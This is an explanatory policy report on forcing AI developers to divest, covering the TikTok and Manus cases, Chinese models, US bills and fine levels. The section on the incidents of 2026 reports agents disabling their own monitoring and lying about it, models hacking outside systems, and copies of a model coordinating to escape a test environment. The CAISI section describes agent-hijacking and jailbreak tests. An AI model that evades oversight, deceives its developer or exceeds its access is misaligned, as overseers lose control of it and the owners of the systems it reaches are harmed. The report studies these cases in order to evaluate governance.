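# Forced divestiture as a way to govern AI developers and model weights

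## What a forced divestiture is and what an AI developer owns

A forced divestiture is a legal order or statute that makes an owner give up a company, a stake in a company, or an asset. Two cases from 2026 show how differently governments use this power. In January, the Chinese company ByteDance closed the sale of TikTok's American business to a joint venture controlled by US investors, after Congress passed a law banning the video app unless ByteDance sold it. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*). In April, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks such as coding or market research on a user's behalf. It had already moved from China to Singapore the year before,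 and Meta reportedly paid more than $2 billion for it (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

### Four forms

The mildest form is a block on a deal that has not yet closed. Nobody gives anything up, since the buyer never became the owner, but the same officials act under the same laws as in the harsher cases. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign purchases for national security risk. CFIUS can suspend a pending deal during its review and can refer it to the President, who can prohibit it. Under section 4565 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President must first find credible evidence that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". The President must also find that other laws, apart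 from those granting emergency economic powers, do not give enough protection. "Might" is a low bar, and under the same section courts cannot review either finding.

China has a comparable system. Its Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, available in English in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, give the decision to an office within the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), led jointly by the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce. The office has 15 working days to decide whether a deal needs review, another 30 for a general review, and another 60 for a special review, which it can extend. The parties may not go ahead with the deal in the meantime.

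An unwinding order is also triggered by a purchase, but it reverses one that has already closed. A US President can direct the Attorney General to ask a federal court for "divestment relief". President Trump's August 2020 order against ByteDance was an unwinding order whose legal basis was ByteDance's earlier acquisition of Musical.ly, another video app. Under Article 12 of the Chinese measures, if the office prohibits a completed deal, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before. This happened to Meta, and Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, describes the decision as probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under these measures. The Chinese office can also order disposal when an investor refuses to file a required report, wins clearance by fraud, or ignores the conditions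 of a clearance and then refuses to correct the breach. In those cases the investor's conduct triggers the sale, although the rules at stake concern the investment rather than product safety.

A divest-or-ban statute shuts a product out of a market unless the owner sells it by a deadline. The legislature sets the terms, and the statute can apply without a purchase to trigger it. The American example is the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 (PAFACA), which Congress wrote for TikTok. Its text appears as a note to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data* (2024). The act names ByteDance and TikTok, and it lets the President add certain other applications with more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary controls the operator and the President determines that the operator presents a significant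 national security threat. A foreign adversary is a country that a US statute or rule names as hostile; under PAFACA these are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

PAFACA pressures an app's owner indirectly by making it unlawful, once the deadline passes, for app stores and hosting companies to carry the app for users in the United States. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each user who reached the app through the violation. The owner can avoid the ban through a qualified divestiture, a sale that the President finds has ended foreign adversary control and any continuing operational relationship, such as cooperation on the algorithm that picks what users see. According to the Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps*, the National Security Division enforces the law. Ordinary security reviews usually end in mitigation agreements, promises about how the company will behave under its foreign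 owner. Schutzen reports in *TikTok on the Clock* that scholars have therefore found PAFACA unusually aggressive.

Finally, a court can order a sale as a remedy after finding that a company broke the law, whatever the owner's nationality. This usually happens under antitrust law, where the Justice Department can ask a judge to break up a company after proving that it holds an illegal monopoly. American judges have recently been unwilling to do this. One refused in September 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and in September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make it sell parts of its advertising technology, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Montoya (2026), who considers Brinkema's ruling too lenient, writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* that she thought a breakup too complex, noted that the plaintiffs had no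 buyer lined up, and expected rules on Google's conduct to achieve the same result. By contrast, the European Commission held that only a partial sale would fix the same conduct, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. Courts can also appoint a receiver, who runs a company in place of its owner, without ordering a sale.

An access order bars buying, using or supplying a product but, unlike a forced divestiture, leaves its ownership unchanged. For example, in 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and to remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

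### What an owner can do

Governments care about ownership because of the powers that come with it. *§ 800.208 Control*, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations that CFIUS applies, defines control as the power to decide important matters in a company, even if no one has used it. These matters include selling the main assets, closing or moving research facilities, approving the budget, ending big contracts and setting policy on secret technical information. They also include appointing or dismissing senior managers or any employee with access to sensitive technology.

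Under the regulation, whether a foreign investor has control depends on its rights as well as the size of its stake. In one of the regulation's worked examples, a foreign fund with 7 percent of the votes controls an American business because it can terminate that business's significant contracts. In another, a foreign company with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control, because beyond the seat it has only standard protections for minority shareholders. PAFACA's test is cruder because it treats a 20 percent stake by owners from an adversary country as control, whatever rights come with the shares, though it also covers smaller owners who can direct the company. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the new TikTok venture.

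Votes and board seats let an owner choose what the company builds and where. Even without them, a foreign investor who can read a laboratory's technical files can take the know-how home. For that reason, CFIUS can review some investments that bring no control. The business must deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive data, and the investment must give the foreign investor access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a part in certain sensitive decisions. An owner with power over staff can act more directly, by telling an engineer it could dismiss to copy a database or alter a product.

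A government may have power over the owner. Schutzen describes the fear in Congress that China could use its intelligence and cybersecurity laws to compel ByteDance to open its data or manipulate content. In this scenario, the state would give an order to the parent company, the parent would pass it to the subsidiary, and the subsidiary's staff would carry it out on American users. A sale removes the parent from that chain. However, Schutzen notes that the evidence of actual harm was mostly classified or speculative.

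China seems to have worried more about losing people and technology through Manus than about intrusion. Crellin quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that China regards AI talent and capabilities as "a core national security asset". The law firm O'Melveny points out that the NDRC order referred to Meta's acquisition of the Manus "project" and named no particular legal entity. That wording fits a concern with people and technology that had left the country, regardless of who held the shares in Singapore.

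### What there is to sell

A buyer of an AI developer gets several different kinds of assets, the most distinctive of which are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. For example, a simple program might estimate the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by one number and adding another. Training adjusts the two numbers until the estimates fit past sales, and those two numbers are then the model. A large language model has billions of numbers and a far more elaborate formula, but it can also be stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

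An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone can download. A hospital could run the model on its own machines without an account, and the developer could not take the copy back. If the hospital then trained its copy further on medical notes, it would have a derivative model, which is any model made by further training, compressing or merging another model's weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival might put a million questions to a paid chatbot, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. The rival's model would gain some of the chatbot's abilities, even though the chatbot's weights never left the developer's servers.

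People who draft orders already account for these distinctions. The order against DeepSeek, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency can't keep DeepSeek's technology by buying it under another company's label.

A developer may own, or have some hold on, the following:

- Published weights. The buyer of the company gets the same files that everyone else can download, along with whatever legal rights the developer kept in them.
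- Unpublished weights. These are worth more to a buyer because outsiders have no copy, at least until someone leaks or steals one. The seller can also keep a copy.
- Training code and data, which are the means of making the next model.
- The hosted service (the website, the app and the connection through which other companies' software uses the model) and the records of its users. User records can need separate treatment in a sale. Before Manus left Meta, it deleted data that certain users had generated since the purchase on December 29, 2025, after giving them time to make backups, as Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) explains.
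- Staff. A company can direct its employees but cannot own them, and they are free to follow the old owner, the new one or neither. When Manus announced on September 1, 2026 that it was independent again, it added that the founding team would go on leading it.
- Computing contracts. Few developers own all the machines they need. Amazon Web Services' *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025) announced one such contract, weeks before Meta's purchase.
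- The name, and licences to use what belongs to others. A licence can stand in for ownership of the central technology: the TikTok joint venture licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data.

A divestiture order can transfer some of these and not others. *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), the White House executive order that approved the TikTok deal, deals separately with the shares, the operation of the algorithms and code, the storage of user data and the monitoring of software updates. Meta's separation from Manus also happened piece by piece. By early June, Meta had barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus declared itself independent almost three months later.

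Manus is an unusual test case because, as Crellin notes, it does not build its own model and its agents run on Western companies' language models. Undoing that purchase therefore meant separating people, code, contracts and user records, but not recovering the weights of a large model that Manus had trained. Recovering the weights would be the hard part with a developer such as DeepSeek.

### Two uses against AI developers

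Blocks, unwinding orders and divest-or-ban statutes all exist for cases where the complaint is about who owns a company. That is the complaint against an adversary-controlled developer, meaning an AI developer that is based in a foreign adversary country or that owners there can direct. A change of owner would resolve it, provided that the sale really happens and that whatever made the developer dangerous passes to the new owner.

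A government might also try to force a sale on a developer, foreign or domestic, that keeps breaking safety rules. Because the complaint is about conduct, a sale helps only if the new owner behaves better than the old one. The closest model is the antitrust remedy, and its recent record is not encouraging. In the Google advertising case, the plaintiffs told Judge Brinkema that the company had adopted new tactics whenever it dropped one that its customers found coercive, and that it had violated remedies abroad. According to Montoya, the judge played down that evidence and reasoned that courts do not break up companies to ensure that they have no incentive to offend again.

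## The case for making adversary-controlled AI developers sell or leave

The argument for forcing the sale of an adversary-controlled developer developed during the dispute over TikTok. Its fullest public statement is in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld PAFACA. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, filed a brief in that case supporting the law. He has since sponsored a bill on Chinese AI and helped lead an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. He and his allies apply most of the TikTok argument to AI, though the remedies they have proposed so far mostly restrict use.

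### The argument against TikTok

The argument starts with Chinese law. The US government told the court that China's National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and companies to support the security authorities, and that the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires companies to give the state full access to their data. If that is right, even honest managers can't lawfully refuse the state's demands. Besides giving formal orders to the parent company, the state could act through a Communist Party committee at ByteDance, headed by the company's chief editor. In 2022 the committee had at least 138 members at the Beijing office, including senior managers.

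Inspecting the product doesn't solve this, because the owner can change it afterwards. TikTok had moved its American recommendation engine onto servers run by the US company Oracle and offered to let Oracle inspect the code. But ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, would still have written that code and every later version of it. Officials doubted that Oracle's review would be good enough, and said that even a perfect review would miss influence that China exerted through the app's commercial features.

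TikTok responded with promises. Its final offer, in August 2022, included a separate American subsidiary with government-approved managers, limits on the data ByteDance could see, and a government power to shut down the app in certain circumstances. Officials rejected it after more than a year of talks because some American data would still have gone to China, ByteDance executives would still have had a say in the American business, and the government lacked the resources and visibility to catch a breach. The government also didn't trust ByteDance to keep its word. Forbes had reported that ByteDance employees misused American users' data even after TikTok set up the subsidiary.

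If the law, inspection and promises are all unreliable, the remaining option is to change the owner, which need not alter anything users see. The court stressed that TikTok's new owners could show exactly the same mix of videos. Supporters can therefore fairly present a sale as milder than a ban, because users keep the app and the seller gets paid.

The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content inside the United States. But it said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands, and the court found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction. The court held that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize". It also declined to second-guess officials about whether to trust ByteDance, so the ruling is weak evidence that their prediction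 was correct. Because the argument is about what Beijing could make an owner do, a company can't rebut it with a clean record.

### From a video app to an AI model

A chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers is the closest match to TikTok. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' chats in China. People type things into a chatbot that they might not post in a video, such as draft contracts or medical symptoms. The developer can replace the model behind the website overnight. Outsiders would find slanted answers harder to spot than slanted videos, because each user sees only their own conversation.

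An agent can do more damage because it acts on a company's systems. The nearest precedent is the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, described in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official. Commerce reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' machines, which made the risk unacceptable however well the product worked. A coding agent may have comparable access. According to the article, the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, and Chinese systems may process millions of fragments of proprietary American code each day.

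This worry was behind the congressional investigation that began in April 2026 with Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) accused both companies of threatening critical infrastructure by building on "Chinese Communist AI models". By July the chairmen were asking about Chinese models in any system with access to sensitive commercial or personal data, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

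The case for restrictions is harder to make for downloaded models. If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer receives no patient data that a Chinese court or ministry could demand. The developer also cannot alter the hospital's copy. Supporters have two replies.

The first argument is that the developer has already had a chance to shape the model during training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee, argues that a company adopting a model also takes on the priorities and choices of the people who trained it, and that "those developers answer to Beijing". It adds that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. That is possible, but those tests can't confirm it, and a sale wouldn't remove any hidden behaviour from copies already downloaded.

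The second reply is about dependence on Chinese models, which the committees compare with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. A model may be harder to remove, since people can rename it, adapt it and build it into other products. *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security on seven Chinese developers, argues that this dependence gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

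Some of that leverage does depend on who owns the developer. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that requires large companies selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. A new owner outside China could offer easier licence terms and keep releasing new versions, so the case for a sale is stronger for future models than for models people have already downloaded.

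Chinese developers have also given American officials a reason to distrust their promises. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a huge scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say the companies used networks of proxies to get around geographic restrictions and broke the American developers' terms of use. A company that evades restrictions and breaks terms of use is a poor candidate for the kind of agreement TikTok offered.

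### What the government's tests found

Most of the test evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST reported the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

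CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

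To measure political slant, CAISI counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the absolute rates were lower than that ratio might suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones.

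The hijacking and jailbreaking figures that supporters of restrictions often cite have little bearing on who should own a developer. Anyone who can write a malicious email can exploit a model that is easy to hijack, whoever owns its developer. A later test suggests that a Chinese developer can do much better without a change of owner. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. When an automated system tailored attacks to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

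Its record on misuse was more mixed. CAISI sent it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks to build working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which summarises a joint British and American test. In any case, people who run an open-weight model themselves can strip out its safeguards.

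The slant results are better evidence of Chinese influence, since a developer has little commercial reason to teach a model the party's view of Taiwan. In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking using a "CCP alignment score", the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about a topic. The model scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored model CAISI had tested, and its English score was lower than R1-0528's. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in its DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports aren't comparable.

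Those numbers fit poorly with the Just Security article's claim that CAISI has found the slant deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. CAISI's 2026 evaluations can't resolve this, because they tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, GLM-5.2 for capability and security, and Kimi K3 for hacking ability, with no slant score published for any of them. The article also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that may matter more to a business. When a prompt touched on topics the party considers sensitive, DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws, a problem that a user checking for propaganda would miss.

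The stakes have risen as Chinese models have improved. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026. By September, according to the House committees, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. This is a strong reason to worry about Chinese open-weight models but a weaker reason to force a sale, since attackers would be using copies that the developer no longer controls.

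### The bills in Congress

PAFACA is still the only main measure that lets an owner choose to sell. The AI bills restrict use, trade or investment.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would have a federal procurement council list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary" and update the list at least every 180 days. Federal agencies would then have to "review and consider" removing listed products, with exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions. That is weaker than the "clear firewall" that co-sponsor Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, promised in remarks that CDO Magazine quoted. Moolenaar introduced the bill on June 25, 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters backed it in the Senate, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce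 No Adversarial AI Act* (2025).

The bill does take ownership into account, counting an entity as foreign-adversary if owners from an adversary country hold at least 20 percent of it, much as PAFACA does. But selling the company might not get its existing models off the list. To remove a product, its owner must certify that a foreign adversary did not produce or develop it. An American buyer of DeepSeek would have trouble certifying that about models trained in Hangzhou.

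The Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act goes much further. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in January 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China and joint AI research with Chinese companies. It would also stop Americans from investing in Chinese AI development. The investment ban would affect American ownership of Chinese companies, but it would not make any Chinese owner sell.

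More recent proposals are milder. A bill that lawmakers advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of the 12 recommendations in the House committees' November report, including an American open-weight program, an inventory of the AI components inside products, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of those she lists would force a sale. Trump administration officials who wanted to act against Chinese models also sought trade and hosting restrictions, which colleagues wary of regulation blocked in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*.

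Supporters of a forced sale could reply that a ban gives an owner a reason to sell, as it did with ByteDance, but this is true only if selling lifts the ban. PAFACA lifts the ban after a sale, but neither Moolenaar's bill nor Hawley's has a similar provision.

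## The case for forcing a sale on developers that keep breaking safety rules

The case against Chinese owners depends on where they are based. A different argument would apply to any developer, including an American one. Under this argument, the state should be able to take control away from the people responsible when a company repeatedly breaks its safety duties. It could dismiss the managers, force the sale of the company, or split off the dangerous part of the business, such as a unit that builds models for hacking.

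Few people have publicly called for this. Most similar proposals would either punish safety failures more mildly or change who owns AI companies for reasons other than safety.

### Who has proposed something close

Some calls for tougher penalties come from developers themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and for a government power to block dangerous ones, much as regulators ground unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Anthropic's written proposal adds fines that depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The plan would not force repeat offenders to sell their companies.

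Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI work and be able to take the licence away. This would be harsher than a forced sale, because a company that lost its licence would have to stop that work, though its owners would keep the company.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has made the most far-reaching proposals on ownership. He wants the government to break up OpenAI, but his reason is jobs, Tangermann reports in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Breakup of OpenAI*. He has also proposed that the public take a 50 percent stake in AI companies and share the returns, according to Quartz. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) discusses a legislative proposal for a public AI wealth fund run by seven commissioners, whose duties would include public safety, worker welfare and fair competition.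 Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", Fortune (2026) reported.

Public ownership might make AI safer, but it would be a poor punishment. If the government took half of every AI company, a careful developer would lose as much as a reckless one, and neither would have a new reason to follow the rules. The case for removing owners because of their safety record therefore needs a different starting point, most obviously the weakness of the present fines.

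### What the fines amount to

Suppose a company breaks a rule whenever it expects to profit from doing so. A fine won't deter it if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the gain is larger than the fine itself, the company will break the rule even when it is certain to be fined.

California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). Under the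 EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*).

The maximum California fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic, which has published its accounts, took in $17 billion in the three months to September 30, 2026, or about $128,000 a minute (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, so the fine equals about 13 minutes of its revenue.

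California and New York had both considered larger fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Even a $30 million fine would have been less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

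The maximum European fine depends heavily on the year it is imposed, because Anthropic has grown so fast. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 13 times the figure for the same period of 2025, which was therefore about $2.6 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's in each year, turnover would be about $4 billion for 2025 and $50 billion for 2026. The maximum fine would then be about $119 million if the Commission imposed it in 2026 and about $1.5 billion in 2027.

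Suppose skipping a required safety assessment lets Anthropic release a model early and earn an extra $100 million, a little over half a day's revenue. The last column of the table shows how likely Anthropic must be to pay the maximum fine for the fine to deter it.

| Fine | Maximum | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue | Chance below which it stops deterring |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | Doesn't deter even at 100% |
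| New York, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | Doesn't deter even at 100% |
| EU, imposed in 2026 | about $119 million | 15 hours | 84% |
| EU, imposed in 2027 | about $1.5 billion | 8 days | 7% |

The $100 million gain is an invented figure, but the result for the two states doesn't depend much on it. A single California fine can't deter any violation worth more than $1 million, however good the state is at catching offenders. A state could charge several violations at once, although California would need 100 maximum fines to cancel out a $100 million gain. Developers also have other reasons to follow the rules, such as keeping their customers and avoiding lawsuits.

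### From larger fines to removal

So far this is an argument for larger fines, and California and New York could copy the European formula without forcing any company to be sold. Supporters of forced sales also need reasons to think that large fines would fail, and they offer two.

A fine may miss the people who make the decisions. At Anthropic, for example, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters but no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. A large fine would cost the founders something through their other shares, but much of it would fall on outside investors with little say over safety. Anthropic could also afford the fine, since its $146.6 billion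 in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would cover a $1.5 billion fine almost a hundred times.

Some harms are also so large that punishing the company afterwards is not enough. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the same managers keep running such a risk, removing them might prevent the disaster, whereas a fine might only make it more expensive for the company. Supporters can add that governments already go beyond fines in other cases, through antitrust break-ups, bank receivership and orders to delete models.

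The threat of removal could also be a strong deterrent. Anthropic's market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a forced sale brought in 10 percent less than that, the owners would lose $175 billion. A one-in-1,750 chance of that loss would cancel out the $100 million gain.

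That calculation overstates the threat, though. Owners who receive a fair price lose control but little money, and there may be almost no chance that a government would go through with a sale. American judges declined to break up Google even after finding that it held illegal monopolies. A poorly targeted order might also achieve nothing. If a court made Anthropic's ordinary shareholders sell, the founders would still have their special share and the trust would still choose most of the directors, so the order would have to cover both that share and the trust's power.

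### The incidents of 2026

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It published six of these in September, under a new disclosure policy. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one of the six, in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI also began introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

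Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

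Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models also contributed to the incidents by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

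The forum post *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously* describes an earlier OpenAI case in which several copies of a model set up a message board inside the company's code to help each other escape their test environment. The post adds Meta to the list of developers whose models have hacked other companies, and argues that none of these developers seems likely to be held liable for negligence.

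These cases give reason to ask whether developers are repeatedly breaking safety rules, but they are a poor measure of which developer is worst, because the companies published most of this information themselves. A developer that looked less carefully for problems, or didn't disclose them, would have a cleaner public record.

### Why an incident is not a violation

An incident is something that goes wrong, and a violation is a breach of a legal duty. A developer can have either without the other. A developer whose model escapes its controls and injures someone has had a serious incident, but it has obeyed California's reporting rule if it reports the incident to the state within 15 days. A developer that never publishes a safety framework breaks the law even if its models harm nobody.

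SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

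The Claude break-ins would probably not qualify on the facts Anthropic has disclosed, since it reported no injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI's monitoring cases come closer. An agent that weakens monitoring and then lies about it has deceived its developer, but California would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI took months to find some of its incidents, but that doesn't show it missed the 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. OpenAI's "critical" rating is its own label and doesn't establish that an incident meets the state's definition.

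An incident can still be evidence of a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a developer promises in its framework to isolate its test systems and then repeatedly leaves them connected to the internet, California could fine it for breaking that promise. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and they can word their promises so vaguely that they are hard to break.

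### Who counts as a persistent violator

None of the three penalty provisions defines a persistent violator, but they contain most of what a definition needs. New York distinguishes first violations from later ones. The European Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement, and must give the company its preliminary findings and a hearing before imposing a fine. It can also fine a company for failing to carry out a measure it has requested. Building on these rules, a law could treat a developer as a persistent violator if it met all four of these conditions:

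- **Number.** A court or regulator has found at least three separate violations within five years.
- **Gravity.** At least two of them created, worsened or concealed a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.
- **Notice.** After each violation, the regulator told the developer in writing what was wrong, heard its answer and set a deadline for fixing it.
- **Failure to correct.** The developer missed a deadline, or the same underlying failing came back after one.

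The thresholds of three violations and five years are judgment calls. Requiring fewer violations would let the state act sooner, but a company could then be forced to sell over a couple of honest mistakes.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would qualify for a forced sale on the current public record, which contains disclosures but no findings of violations. Even if a regulator found that Anthropic's faulty test setup broke the law, the four break-ins should count as one violation if they all happened before anyone noticed the fault. A fifth break-in through the same fault, after a regulator's deadline for fixing it, would count as a failure to correct. Counting every incident separately would punish the developers that disclose most and encourage others to disclose less.

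A developer that keeps missing reporting deadlines for minor matters would meet every condition for a forced sale except seriousness, so larger fines would suit it better. A developer that doesn't look for incidents is harder to deal with, since it can't report what it hasn't discovered. But SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how it identifies incidents. If a regulator found this part of the framework missing or ignored, it could order better monitoring by a set date, and continued failure would then count against the developer.

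Some developers might fix each violation and then create the same danger in another way. The plaintiffs in the Google advertising case made a similar complaint about the company's changing tactics. The last condition therefore refers to the underlying failing. A developer that stops one team from testing hacking agents on live networks, but then lets another team do it, has not corrected that failing.

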